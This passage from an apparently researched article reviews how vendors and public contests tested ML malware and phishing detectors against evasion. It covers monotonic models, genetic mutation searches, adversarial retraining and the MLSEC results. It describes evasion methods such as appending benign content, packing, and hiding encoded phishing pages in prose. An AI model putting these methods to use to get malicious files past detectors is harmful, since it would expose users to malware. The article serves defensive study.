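*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) explains that training software can enforce the rule by setting any negative weight to zero after each update. Harmless files still influence the model because they help determine how much suspicious evidence it needs to flag a file.

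Two made-up models show the difference. Both flag files that score 0.5 or more. The ordinary model gives +2 for a command to download and run a file, +2 for functions that write into another program's memory, and −0.5 for each string typical of games, with *b* = −2.5. The monotonic model gives +1.5 for each of the two suspicious features and 0 for game strings, with *b* = −2.

| File | Ordinary score | Monotonic score |
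|---|---|---|
| Malware with both suspicious features | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| The same malware with eight game strings added | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| A harmless game with both features and eight game strings | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| The original malware with its download command hidden | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The added strings get the malware past the ordinary model but have no effect on the monotonic one. The monotonic model also flags the harmless game, because harmless evidence cannot lower a file's score in that model. Raising the threshold above 0.73 would prevent that false alarm but let the malware through. Hiding the download command gets the malware past both models.

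### What monotonicity costs

Microsoft credits the idea to researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) trained monotonic decision trees and tested them on a collection of over a million programs from VirusTotal. They first asked which features an attacker could easily change, and in which direction. An attacker can easily add an import but can't easily remove one that the malware uses, so the researchers could keep imports. An attacker can easily make any change to the internet addresses that the malware contacts, so the researchers dropped those. They kept seven of the 13 feature categories in full and one in part.

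The resulting model detected 62% of malware at a 1% false positive rate, about 13% less than an unrestricted model. Incer and colleagues call this drop the "cost of security". The guarantee covers only the changes they judged easy for attackers to make, and part of the drop comes from discarding features rather than from the monotonic rule.

Fleshman and colleagues measured the benefit more directly by attacking models with and without the restriction. They tested MalConv, the neural network that reads raw bytes, and a logistic regression on short byte sequences. They assumed a white-box attacker who could add as much content as needed to an unused section of the file. The detection rates in the table are for unaltered malware.

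| Model | Evasion rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| MalConv, ordinary | 95.4% | 97.2% |
| MalConv, non-negative weights | 0.6% | 88.8% |
| Byte sequences, ordinary | 100% | 98.7% |
| Byte sequences, non-negative weights | 0% | 88.5% |

The attack got every file past the ordinary byte-sequence model by adding at most 41 harmless sequences. The restricted models stopped nearly all of these attacks but missed about one in nine unaltered malicious files. Fleshman and colleagues did not hold the false positive rate fixed in this comparison, so the loss in detection at a product's strict threshold could be quite different.

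The 0.6% came from a flaw in how MalConv represents files. MalConv pads short files to a fixed length with a special value. Malicious files in the training set tended to be smaller, so the model learned to treat padding as weak evidence of malware. Adding a section to a file, even one filled with random bytes, replaced some of the padding and lowered the score.

In a neural network, non-negative weights in the last layer guarantee only that the score rises with that layer's inputs. The score can still fall if an earlier layer turns added content into smaller inputs. *Mal2GCN* (2021), which describes a detector that analyzes the calls between a program's functions, found that both main parts of its network needed non-negative weights to resist added harmless code. It also cites studies that later evaded the non-negative version of MalConv by appending bytes. Logistic regression has no earlier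 layers, but the way software computes its features can cause the same problem.

### Monotonic models in Defender

Defender's first monotonic models were logistic regressions. Microsoft deployed them in late 2018 and described them in July 2019 in *New machine learning model sifts through the good to unearth the bad in evasive malware*. Three were in use by then. One of them protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else had blocked.

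That figure comes from customers' machines, so it is better evidence of practical value than a simulation, but it doesn't measure resistance to evasion. It counts devices, so one widespread piece of malware could account for many of them. Some of the files may also have escaped the other models for reasons unrelated to added harmless content. The post gives neither an evasion rate nor a false positive rate for the monotonic models.

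Signed malware is one reason Microsoft wanted models that ignore evidence that a file is safe. Some attackers impersonate real businesses to obtain trusted certificates and then sign their malware with them. LockerGoga, ransomware used against industrial companies in early 2019, carried such a signature. Defender's monotonic models do not count a signature as evidence that a file is safe.

Incer and colleagues, by contrast, had let a signature count in a file's favor because they thought malware authors would struggle to get one from a trusted authority. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but a monotonic model's safety depends on whether its designers are right about what attackers can change.

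Microsoft also pointed to an attack in which researchers had recently appended strings from a computer game to well-known malware and password-stealing tools. It called monotonic models key to preventing such attacks. This claim is mathematically sound for a monotonic model that already flags the original file, but in its post Microsoft doesn't report testing Defender against the altered files.

The monotonic models detect less malware overall than ordinary ones, so Defender runs both kinds and combines their results in stacked ensembles. This recovers some of the lost detection, but the combined score isn't necessarily monotonic. If added strings lower an ordinary model's score, the ensemble's score can fall even though the monotonic score stays the same. The guarantee holds only if the monotonic model can block a file by itself. The harmless game in the example would then be blocked too,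 so that model needs a threshold high enough to keep false alarms rare.

Attackers can still remove suspicious features or hide them, for example by packing the file. Fleshman and colleagues left packing out of their tests and suggested analyzing what the program does when it runs. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the monotonic rule to logs of this behavior, so each new line can only raise the estimated probability of malware. An attacker could still replace suspicious actions with less suspicious ones, but that takes more work than adding strings to a file.

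### Microsoft's statements since 2019

As of July 2025, Microsoft's documentation still listed "adversary-hardened monotonic models" among Defender's cloud defenses, with stacked ensembles to combine the results. The wording is identical to a passage in Microsoft's 2019 overview of Defender. The documentation suggests that both defenses remain in use but gives no measure of how well they now resist evasion. It also lists tools that unpack malware or run it in isolation, which address some of what monotonic models miss.

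Microsoft's newer published work on evasion concerns network traffic. *Collaborative Research by Microsoft and NVIDIA on Real-Time Immunity* (Starosta, Allen and Varma, 2025) describes training attack and defense models together to improve a detector of malicious payloads. It reports more than 95% accuracy on adversarial benchmarks, but no false positive rate and no comparison with the detector before this training. Much of the work went into speed. Moving the detector from CPUs to optimized GPUs cut the response time from 1,240 milliseconds to under eight, fast enough to check live traffic. In November 2025, Starosta and colleagues still described deployment as a future step and did not say whether the detector would become part of Defender.

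## Trend Micro and CrowdStrike generate evasive malware to retrain their detectors

Trend Micro and CrowdStrike altered actual malware files to use as training data, whereas Microsoft's published simulations changed only the inputs to its models. In 2018, Trend Micro published figures on how hard such files are to make. In 2023, CrowdStrike described a much larger system and gave figures on how much retraining helped.

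### Trend Micro's genetic search

Trend Micro's *Making Machine Learning Systems Robust for Security* describes a search that starts from one malware file, the seed, which the detector flags with a high score. The researchers had prepared 32 ways to change the file. If each change is either made or left out, there are about 4.3 billion combinations, far too many to try. The researchers therefore used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates from each generation and recombines them to make the next.

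The search runs in a loop:

1. Make a batch of new files by applying a random selection of the changes to the seed.
2. Have the detector score every file.
3. Pick new seeds from the files that went undetected or that got the lowest scores.
4. Make the next batch by recombining the changes in those seeds, with some new random changes if desired.
5. Repeat for a set number of rounds, such as 200, and collect all the undetected files.

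The score matters most in the third step. Suppose one change lowers a file's score from 0.99 to 0.90 and another leaves it at 0.99. The detector still flags both files, but the lower score shows that the first change helped. If the detector returned only a yes or no, the two changes would look the same.

Many of the changes damage the file, so the researchers also ran the new files in a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing suspicious programs. They describe this as a check that the file still executes. It doesn't show that the malware still works, because a program can start and then crash before it does any harm.

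Trend Micro doesn't identify the detector, so it's unclear whether this was the model in the company's products. The company also doesn't give the detector's threshold or the number of malware files used as starting points.

### Most of the altered files were broken

The genetic search produced one undamaged, undetected file for every 60 it generated. The researchers then hid the score and tried brute force, which applies changes without guidance and produced one such file in 500. When they used such a file as the seed for another batch, the yield rose.

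| Method | Undamaged | Undetected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search, score visible | Not reported | Not reported | 1 in 60 (1.7%) |
| Brute force, score hidden | 3% | 7% | 1 in 500 (0.2%) |
| Brute force from a successful file | 3% | About 50% | 1 in 67 (1.5%) |

Multiplying the two preceding rates gives 0.03 × 0.07 = 0.0021, or one in 476, which is close to the brute-force yield of one in 500 that Trend Micro reported. This calculation assumes that damaged and working files are equally likely to escape detection. Either that assumption was about right for these files or Trend Micro calculated its figure the same way.

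Damage to the files was the bigger obstacle. If every file had survived the changes, 7% would have been usable. Trend Micro points out that its changes to the file structure were fundamental, whereas eight of the ten evasive files that Endgame checked still ran properly. The low yield is therefore mostly due to rough editing and is weak evidence that the detector was hard to fool. An attacker who made gentler edits could expect a higher yield.

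### Hiding the score mainly delays the first success

Trend Micro concluded that a visible score is a security hole and that products should hide it. Its yields support this advice, but hiding the score helps less as the attack goes on. An attacker who can't see the score needs about 500 files to get the first success, but can then use that success as a seed and needs about 67 files for each further one. The table shows the average number of files needed at these rates.

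| Usable files wanted | Score visible | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 500 |
| 10 | 600 | 1,100 |
| 100 | 6,000 | 7,100 |

Without the score, an attacker has to generate about eight times as many files to get one that works, but only 18% more to get 100.

Even the eightfold difference may overstate the score's value, because the genetic search both used the score and reused its successes, while the first round of brute force did neither. A fairer comparison would run the same genetic search with and without scores. Endgame's 2017 test was closer to that comparison and found no benefit from the score, although its agent used scores as rewards rather than to choose which files to keep.

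Newer attacks don't need the detector's score. In 2026, McFadden and colleagues trained a program that receives only the detector's verdict and learns both how to change the malware and when to query the detector. What it learned on some malware and detectors also worked on others. Its mean success rate was 20.9% to 39.2% higher, in relative terms, than those of earlier methods. The program was tested on Android malware detectors, so its success rate doesn't carry over to Windows products, but hiding the score doesn't stop a well-designed search.

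### Recording the attacker's attempts

Both searches need many verdicts from the detector. If the detector runs in the cloud, as some of Defender's models do, the vendor can record every prediction, along with who requested it, when and from where, and may notice the search. Trend Micro was especially worried about free trial tools that include a local model, and advised vendors to limit their distribution.

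A vendor that spots an attack can return fake results or close the attacker's account. Trend Micro recommended its own XGen products for this, and its *New Research Reveals How Adversarial Attacks Can Subvert Machine Learning Systems* later repeated the advice. Neither article reports how many attacks the company caught this way or how often it mistook a customer for an attacker. A customer who received fake results by mistake could trust a malicious file.

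Counting submissions may not be enough to spot an attack, because an attacker can discard the broken files before sending anything to the vendor. At Trend Micro's rates, the attacker would then need to submit about 14 working files on average for one success, again assuming that whether a file breaks is unrelated to whether it is detected. A vendor would do better to look for a series of closely related files from the same source.

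Trend Micro also recommended combining several detection methods, partly because this confuses the attacker. If a product blocks a file without revealing which method caught it, the attacker can't tell whether the last change fooled the machine-learning model, so the search gets poor feedback even when it is making progress.

### Malware that resembles harmless files

All 32 changes make existing malware look more harmless. Trend Micro warned that attackers can also start with a legitimate program and insert malicious code into it. Most of the resulting file is still the original program, so a model may score it as harmless.

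Training on such files can cause false alarms. Malware called PTCH_NOPLE modifies dnsapi.dll, a standard Windows file that helps programs look up internet addresses. The infected copies closely resemble the clean ones. According to Trend Micro, some companies' models had higher false positive rates as a result.

Adversarial training carries the same risk. Trend Micro's remedy was a separate check for known legitimate files. It compares a flagged file with known clean versions using a fingerprint called TLSH, which is similar for similar files. If the fingerprints are close and the files have the same chain of digital signatures, the product can treat the alarm as false. The signature requirement should keep an infected copy from passing just because it resembles the clean file.

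Trend Micro recommended generating adversarial samples and retraining on them throughout a model's life. It had also generated samples automatically with generative adversarial networks, the method of competing networks that Endgame used for DeepDGA. But it didn't publish detection rates from before and after retraining, so its article provides evidence about the attack but not about whether retraining helps.

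### CrowdStrike's twin files

In CrowdStrike's *Hardening Neural Networks for Computer Security Against Adversarial Attack* (2019), data scientist David Elkind offered a different way to train on altered files. He addressed one simple trick, adding text to the end of a PE file. This changes the file's size, the randomness of its bytes and several other features, but the program runs as before.

Elkind made a "twin" of every training file by appending random text to it. He then trained a neural network to treat each file and its twin alike. A neural network turns a file's features *x* into an internal list of numbers, *h*(*x*), before it reaches a verdict. If *x'* holds the twin's features, training tries to minimize

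classification error + *λ* ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x'*)‖.

The second term is the distance between the two internal lists, and *λ* sets its weight. For example, if the lists are (2, 1) and (2, 4), the distance is 3, so with a *λ* of 0.01 the term adds 0.03 to the total. The network can reduce this penalty by relying less on features that appended text changes.

Elkind also made twins of harmless files, so added text didn't reveal the correct label. This design avoided the problem that editing marks caused in Endgame's retraining test.

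The network worked best with *λ* around 0.01 or 0.001, and larger values made it less accurate. Elkind also simulated an attacker who keeps adding random text to detected malware until it passes. The networks trained on twins were harder to evade than the ordinary one at every value of *λ* he tried, and the differences were statistically significant.

However, random text is a weak attack, and training used the same change. An attacker who added text from harmless programs might do better. The penalty only discourages large differences between twins, so it doesn't guarantee, as a monotonic model would, that added content can't lower the score.

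Elkind expected the method to work for other additions, such as unused sections and imports. He made some of these changes with LIEF, the editing library that Endgame had used, but LIEF then couldn't read the files it had written. The software that computes EMBER's features relied on LIEF, so it couldn't process the files either.

The experiments used the public EMBER data from 2017. CrowdStrike stressed that its products use different data and features, and that the results did not indicate how well those products work.

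### The Adversarial Pipeline

By October 2022, CrowdStrike routinely retrained its detectors on adversarial samples, according to its *From Data to Deployment* (2022). The company had automated much of the process. Training a model took a day, and evaluating it took data scientists about an hour. Falcon, CrowdStrike's security platform, runs one model on the customer's machine. If that model doesn't flag a file, Falcon sends the file's features to a second model in the cloud.

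CrowdStrike's *Leveraging the Dark Side* (2023) describes the Adversarial Pipeline, the system that makes the samples. It has separate generators for different file formats, because a change that is harmless in one format may break a file in another. Each generator has a list of attacks that researchers can configure. An attack might add a megabyte of random English words to a piece of malware, or sections of code from a clean program.

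The company says the generators run in parallel and can produce millions of unique samples. Researchers can add new attacks as CrowdStrike's threat analysts or outsiders discover them.

The generators produce complete files that can run on a machine protected by Falcon, whereas purely mathematical methods produce what CrowdStrike calls "sterile" samples, which may not correspond to any working program.

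CrowdStrike doesn't say how many of the files still behave like the original malware, or how it checks. The failure rate can be very high: Trend Micro's search damaged about 97% of its files. A pipeline that mostly adds unused content should break far fewer, but among millions of files even a small failure rate would put many broken ones into the training data.

### How much retraining helped

In an experiment, CrowdStrike added adversarial samples to the training data in several steps. The detection rate rose from 80% to 90% at a fixed false positive rate, so the model missed half as much malware as before. CrowdStrike reports improvement across a wide range of false positive rates.

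CrowdStrike's test is better than Endgame's because it holds the false positive rate fixed, so the retrained model can't raise its detection rate just by flagging more files. But CrowdStrike doesn't give the false positive rate, and a gain at 1% would be much less useful than the same gain at 0.001%.

The company also reports a 19% increase in "retention of malware samples at high confidence levels". This presumably means that more of the altered malware still received a high score, since CrowdStrike adds that scores stayed close to those of the original files. It doesn't define the measure or say whether the 19% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. If the model originally retained 60% of the samples, a relative increase would bring it to about 71%, while a percentage-point increase would bring it to 79%.

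These are the company's own figures, and outsiders can't check them without the data or the model. Several missing details affect what they mean:

- **The test files.** CrowdStrike says it chose them to resemble real-world samples, but not how many there were or what share of the malware had been altered. The gain could be in resistance to evasion, in ordinary detection or in both.
- **The attacks.** CrowdStrike doesn't report holding any generator back from training to use only in the test. Without that, the model may have learned to recognize the marks its generators leave, as in Endgame's test.
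- **The amount of data.** The retrained model saw more malware than the original. CrowdStrike reports no comparison with a model that received the same number of extra unaltered files.
- **The attacker's response.** CrowdStrike describes no test in which an attacker searched for new weaknesses in the retrained model.

CrowdStrike calls the new samples "out-of-sample", which suggests that it kept at least some data separate from the training set. How it split the data matters because one malware file can produce thousands of similar variants. If some go into the training set and others into the test set, the model can do well on the test by recognizing the original file.

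CrowdStrike (2025) later demonstrated this problem with other data. It trained models to recognize malicious programs from their behavior, using many observations from each computer. When it divided the observations at random, related ones ended up in both the training and test sets, and the tests overestimated how well the models would do on new computers. Keeping all observations from a computer in the same set gave a more realistic estimate. For altered malware, the equivalent would be to keep every variant of a file in the same set.

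A careful split makes the performance estimate more accurate but doesn't necessarily produce a better model. In a second experiment, CrowdStrike used each kind of split to decide when to stop training. The model stopped using the random split did better on realistic data, with a ROC AUC of 0.966, compared with 0.948 for the model stopped using the careful split.

CrowdStrike says it uses the pipeline's samples to train its product models, so this work probably reached customers. But it describes the 80% as an experimental detection rate and gives no matching figures for a released version of Falcon. CrowdStrike also mentions an SE Labs test in which Falcon stopped all the ransomware without a false alarm. That test covered the whole platform, including its behavioral detection, so it can't show what the pipeline contributed.

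### Keeping the training data and the product stable

Košťál and Jureček found that a detector failed badly when mislabeled altered malware made up just 0.5% of its training data. Mislabeling is much less of a risk for the files the pipeline generates, because they are made from known malware. Altered files from real attackers are harder to label.

In an article on cleaning its training data, CrowdStrike estimated that at most 0.5% of the labels in a collection of 700,000 samples were wrong. This matches Košťál and Jureček's figure only by coincidence, and the two aren't directly comparable because CrowdStrike counted labeling errors of every kind. A low overall error rate also isn't reassuring if the errors are concentrated in evasive malware. CrowdStrike uses models to find suspicious labels and has experts review a sample of files. It considers the low-confidence cases particularly valuable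 for further training.

Frequent retraining can also disrupt customers even if the false positive rate stays the same. Suppose the old and new versions of a model each flag ten harmless files in a million. If they flag different files, customers see ten new false alarms. In March 2025, CrowdStrike described a change to how it trains its gradient-boosted trees that makes the models more predictable and reduces the time its researchers spend on these new false alarms.

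### Later work at the two companies

Neither company appears to have published newer results from these attacks. In mid-2026, CrowdStrike's introductory page *Adversarial AI and Machine Learning* still referred readers to the 2023 post for an explanation of how Falcon is protected.

CrowdStrike's *Byte Back*, from 2025, describes a different kind of detector. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, and it reads a file's raw bytes. It considerably outperformed a tree-based model on shellcode, small pieces of code that attackers often use to take control of a program. The company says the new approach helps models "understand" malware instead of looking for markers, but it reports no evasion test. MalConv also read raw bytes and was easy to fool with added content, so such a test would be useful before the model goes into a product.

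CrowdStrike also helped build EMBER2024, which includes a challenge set of evasive malware that could be used to check the pipeline's results. In its post about the dataset, CrowdStrike doesn't report how Falcon's models perform on those files.

Trend Micro's recent work on adversarial attacks has focused on language models. In August 2025, the company described simulated attacks on these models. By April 2026, its researchers had developed a classifier for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads.

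According to Trend Micro's *TrendAI Reports Nation State Activity in H1 2026 APT Activity Roundup* (2026), groups aligned with China used generative AI to build malware iteratively. The announcement doesn't say that they tested each version against a machine-learning detector. But an attacker who can rewrite and recompile the source code doesn't need to edit a finished program, which avoids much of the damage that ruined most of Trend Micro's files in 2018.

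## Microsoft's AI Red Team, Counterfit and the public evasion contests

Microsoft also has a company-wide AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses. Microsoft says this work began in 2019. The team combines experts in security, adversarial machine learning and responsible AI, the company's term for preventing harms such as unfair or false output, so its work extends well beyond malware. The two exercises it has made public through MITRE's ATLAS didn't involve security detectors. For detectors, the better public evidence comes from a series of contests that Microsoft helped to run, in which outsiders attacked malware and phishing models.

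### How Counterfit works

The team began with scripts, each written to attack one particular model. It turned them into a general tool called Counterfit, which Microsoft released as open source in May 2021. Counterfit mostly automates attacks from existing libraries, at first the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and TextAttack. A run against a phishing detector would go roughly like this:

1. The tester writes a target wrapper, a short piece of code that passes an input to the model and returns its answer in a standard form.
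2. The tester picks a message that the model flags and an attack from the library, with default, random or custom settings.
3. The attack alters the message, and the wrapper sends the new version to the model.
4. The attack uses the model's answer to decide what to alter next.
5. The run ends when the verdict changes or the attack runs out of attempts.
6. Counterfit keeps a log of the attack, which data scientists can use to study how the model failed.

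Suppose the model flags anything that scores above 0.5, and the original message scores 0.92. Replacing one word lowers the score to 0.81, so the attack keeps that change. Another replacement raises the score, so the attack drops it. After a few dozen attempts, the score falls to 0.48 and the model classifies the message as harmless.

Because the wrapper hides the model's inner workings, a tester can run the same attacks on a model in any cloud or on a local machine. The tester can also repeat the attacks after a fix to see whether it helped.

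A run like this counts as a success if the verdict changes, whether or not the altered malware still works. Matilda Rhode, a security researcher at Airbus, touched on this in a comment published with the release, calling it vital to learn which feature-space attacks are possible in the problem space. In December 2021, Microsoft added support for Windows executables and web pages, along with white-box attacks and attacks that try to copy a model. Neither announcement mentions a check that an altered program still runs, so a tester would have to add one.

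Microsoft said in 2021 that it routinely used Counterfit to replay known attacks against its production AI services, which it didn't name, and that it was piloting the tool on models still in development.

### The published exercises

ATLAS grew out of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft, MITRE and other organizations released in October 2020. Two of the matrix's case studies describe attacks by Microsoft's red teams on Microsoft systems. Microsoft wanted the case studies to help security analysts run similar exercises in their own organizations.

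The first concerns Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing service. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes the target only as an internal Azure service that the AI Red Team set out to disrupt. A talk by Hyrum Anderson, who had moved from Endgame to Microsoft, appears to describe the same exercise in more detail. According to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* (2021), the target was a model that chooses the physical machine for each container or virtual machine a user requests.

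The team started with valid login details, assuming a real attacker could get them by phishing. It then found that anyone could read the training data and key parts of the data-collection process, which was enough to build a rough copy of the model. The team didn't know what logging or monitoring surrounded the real model, so it used the copy offline to look for requests that would make the model put too much work on one machine. It then logged in through another account, requested those resources and ran programs that used a lot of processing power and memory, causing other containers on the same machine to lose service.

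According to the ATLAS record, whose steps PromptRiskDB reproduces in *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, the team used the target model itself to craft the inputs, then checked them through an exposed interface. Anderson instead described a "poor man's" replica that was probably not identical to the production model. If he is right, the team developed the attack on a surrogate model and transferred it to a live system, which is harder than a white-box attack.

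Anderson advised companies to protect their training data and add sanity checks, such as a limit that stops a model from over-allocating resources. The article doesn't report whether Microsoft changed the service. His warning that internal models are not "safe by default" also applies to detectors, since a vendor can hide a model on its servers and still leave its training data readable.

The second exercise targeted a new product for running AI "at the edge", on devices close to where the data is produced rather than in a data center. According to Hack Liberty's copy of the original case study, the Azure Red Team queried a publicly available version of the model and studied its answers. The team then built an automated system that kept altering an image until the model misclassified it. The target was an image model, not a security detector, and the case study gives no success rate.

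Microsoft appears to have published no AI Red Team results for any of its security classifiers, such as an evasion rate for a Defender model, a list of weaknesses or a comparison from before and after a repair. The simulations that the Defender team presented in 2018 come closest, but they altered the inputs to an ensemble rather than malware. Outsiders can't tell whether the AI Red Team has attacked Microsoft's detectors, but it may well have, since Counterfit can handle Windows executables and the company used it on production services.

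### How the contests worked

In late 2018, while still at Endgame, Anderson proposed a public evasion contest to Zoltan Balazs of MRG Effitas, a company that tests antivirus products. They ran it the next year with VMRay, which makes a sandbox for analyzing malware. By 2020, Anderson had moved to Microsoft and Balazs to the network security company CUJO AI, and the contest moved with them. It later became known as MLSEC.

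| Year | Main organizers and partners | Models attacked | What attackers could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Endgame, MRG Effitas, VMRay | Three public malware models | The full models |
| 2020 | Microsoft, CUJO AI, VMRay | One public malware model and two from contestants | One full model, yes or no from the others |
| 2021 | Microsoft, CUJO AI, NVIDIA, VMRay, MRG Effitas | Six malware models from contestants, seven phishing models | Yes or no for malware, scores for phishing |
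| 2022 | Adversa AI, CUJO AI, Robust Intelligence | Eight phishing models, one face recognition system | Scores |

In the malware contests, attackers received 50 malicious files and earned a point each time an altered file got past a model. A sandbox ran each altered file to check that it still behaved like the original. Attackers earned nothing for files that failed this check.

This check was more thorough than anything in the Endgame tests, but it was difficult to run. In MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest*, Balazs describes three weeks in 2019 when the system rejected working files and accepted broken ones. His account of the 2020 contest, CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes*, describes a worse failure. For the last five days, a bug made the system accept every file, even those that crashed. Ryan Reeves was declared the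 winner but lost first place when Balazs found the mistake. A vendor that skips this check or gets it wrong could also misjudge which attacks matter.

### The first contest had unrealistic targets

The three models in 2019 were EMBER, MalConv and the version of MalConv with non-negative weights. Endgame set their thresholds so that each model detected all 50 files, which gave the two neural networks false positive rates above 50%. Ceschin's *Shallow Security* reports that, on a clean Windows installation, ordinary MalConv flagged 71% of the programs, the non-negative version flagged 88% and EMBER flagged none.

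About 70 people registered, and 11 evaded at least one model. William Fleshman, the lead author of the study that introduced the non-negative version of MalConv, was the first to reach the maximum of 150 points. Another contestant matched him a few hours later. These two and other contestants appended data to the files, added sections from harmless programs or packed them. Some of the added sections broke the malware, and packing worked on only some files.

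The perfect scores are surprising at such low thresholds, because an altered file had to look more harmless than most real programs. But the attackers had the complete models and could test their files on their own computers, which someone attacking a cloud detector can't do.

### Hiding the malware worked better than disguising it

The 2020 contest added a defender track, in which contestants submitted detectors for others to attack. A detector had to catch at least 90% of malware with a false positive rate of no more than 1% on a hidden set of files, and return a result within five seconds. The organizers received only two valid submissions and added an EMBER model as the third target.

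Quiring, Pirch and colleagues (2020), in *Against All Odds*, describe the winning detector, which they named PEberus. It blocked a file if any one of its parts objected. The parts included:

- four versions of the EMBER model, with features that attackers can easily change removed or limited
- a monotonic model
- signatures for well-known malware families
- checks for content in places a program doesn't use
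- a memory of files it had already flagged, so that it could recognize a slightly altered version of one

| Detector | Share of successful samples that evaded it |
|---|---|
| PEberus | 23% |
| Second contestant's model | 58% |
| EMBER-based model | 94% |

These rates exclude attempts that failed against all three detectors, because the organizers checked a file's behavior only after it had evaded at least one. The 94% therefore means that nearly every file that evaded any detector also evaded the EMBER-based model, not that 94% of all attempts succeeded.

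A genetic search that added content from harmless programs never got a file past PEberus. Self-signed certificates got 18% of the files past it. Only one team evaded it with all 50, by encoding the malware inside another program that restored it when run. PEberus examined only the contents of files, so it couldn't detect the hidden malware. Quiring and colleagues suggested also analyzing what a file does when it runs.

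SECRET, a research group at the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil, won the attacker track with the maximum score. It had also built the second-placed detector. The team needed only 741 queries to the contest's detectors because it tested its attacks on its own models first. Quiring and colleagues found that most attackers relied on knowledge of malware and static analysis rather than on machine-learning methods.

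### The best detector of 2021 flagged most harmless files

In 2021 the organizers banned programs that carry the original malware and write it to disk, because a real antivirus product would probably catch the malware there. SECRET adapted its carrier program to restore the malware in memory instead. The method didn't work for every file, since some malware depends on having its own copy on disk.

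SECRET won again with 196 of a possible 300 points. Its provisional results show that it used 600 queries, about a fifth as many as the runner-up, who scored 167. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* notes that, for the first time, no one reached the maximum score. The targets may have been better, but the new rule and the more varied malware also made the contest harder.

SECRET won the defender track too. CUJO AI reports that contestants evaded the top detectors less than 0.2% of the time in almost 90,000 submissions. That figure depends mainly on how many bad attempts people made. The query counts in SECRET's table add up to about 87,000, close to CUJO AI's total, and one contestant made 55,701 of those queries. SECRET gives its own detector a "bypass rate" of 4.18%, which is that detector's share of the 3,874 evasions across all six models. Neither percentage measures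 how often a skilled attacker would succeed.

A bigger problem was false alarms. SECRET had tuned its detector to flag as much as possible while still passing the entry test. The detector had a low false positive rate on files from a clean Windows installation, but it flagged almost everything in other collections of harmless programs. SECRET acknowledged this and concluded that the contest had rewarded overfitting, where a detector does well on the test files but not on others.

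Kaspersky's *How we took part in MLSEC and (almost) won* reports the same thing from tests of the contest's models on ordinary programs such as Notepad and 7-Zip. Several models often flagged these programs, and SECRET's model flagged most of the clean files. Both teams urged the organizers to test future entries on more varied harmless files. No vendor could sell the winning detector, so its resistance to evasion is weak evidence of what a usable product could achieve.

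### Kaspersky's surrogate attack failed

Kaspersky's attempt at the malware track is a useful test of whether an attack built on one model transfers to others. Its team trained a neural network on the EMBER data, assuming that the other contestants would do the same, and used it to decide how to change each file's byte counts and strings. The altered files also scored much lower on other kinds of models that Kaspersky had trained on the same data.

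Five of the six contest models still detected the modified malware. The sixth was a poor detector that almost any change could fool. The Kaspersky team suspected that the other models either did not use the features it had changed or cut off the sections it had added. Samples built with a surrogate can therefore fool every model in the attacker's own lab and still fail against a target that prepares its inputs differently.

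The team then studied which features mattered most and made the malware's structure resemble that of a clean Windows file. This earned about 180 points, enough for second place, before the contest checked the files' behavior. But the contest's sandbox was having technical problems, so the researchers had tested the files on their own system, which worked somewhat differently. Some files failed the official check, and Kaspersky finished sixth.

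### CUJO AI's phishing models

The organizers added phishing pages in 2021 because web pages are easier to edit than Windows programs. Contestants had to change ten artificial phishing pages so that CUJO AI's models scored them below 0.1. Each altered page still had to look identical to the original in a screenshot taken by an automated browser.

CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* describes seven models of increasing difficulty that the company made. The first used every feature as measured, and the others limited more and more features to a fixed range. For example, if a model treats any page with over 1,000 words as having 1,000, an attacker gains nothing by adding words beyond that. This simple defense works much like a weak form of monotonicity, since it limits how far any one feature can lower the score.

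Four of the nine teams evaded all seven models with all ten pages. Kaspersky won the tiebreak by using the fewest queries.

| Attacker | Queries used for a perfect score |
|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 320 |
| Second place | 343 |
| Third place (Ryan Reeves) | 608 |
| Fourth place | 9,982 |
| CUJO AI's own testers | About 5,000 |

Kaspersky had considered training a surrogate model but decided it would take too many queries, because another team had already reached the maximum score with 343. It first submitted a few harmless pages, including some from Wikipedia, and four of the models scored them well above 0.1, so the phishing pages had to look more harmless than real harmless pages. After several failed attempts, Kaspersky hid an encoded copy of each phishing page in a long passage of ordinary prose and used a script to rebuild the page in the visitor's browser. The prose made the mix of characters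 look natural to the models.

CUJO AI's testers had found a similar trick before the contest, but they needed about 15 times as many queries as Kaspersky, even though they knew something about how the system worked. CUJO AI had expected the task to be fairly difficult, and it admitted that the best outside solutions were more elegant and more general than its own. A vendor that had relied on its own test would have greatly overestimated how many queries an attacker needs, and might have set the threshold for its suspicious-query alarms too high.

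Kaspersky concluded that real products shouldn't rely on a page's HTML alone. It also expected the malware track to help make its own models less vulnerable, but didn't describe a specific change to a product.

### The repair in 2022

CUJO AI changed its models for the next contest. The 2021 models used only a page's source code, in which an encoded page looks like meaningless text. For the new contest, the company also interpreted each page, extracted its document object model (the structure a browser builds from the code), and trained some of the models on it. According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022*, the previous year's attempts no longer worked.

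This addresses the actual weakness, because a phishing page has to show its real content to the victim. It also takes more computing time than reading the code. Attackers still found ways around the new models, and Adversa AI, which prepared the face recognition track, concluded that both systems were vulnerable to evasion. CUJO AI's closing post gives no evasion rate or false positive rate, so it's unclear how much harder the task became. The organizers had also removed the limits on queries. Contestants sent 78,214 requests to the phishing models, but the winner, Biagio Montaruli, didn't send the most.

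CUJO AI doesn't say whether the repair reached its commercial products. The organizers dropped the malware tracks that year but said they might return.

### The contest files and real antivirus products

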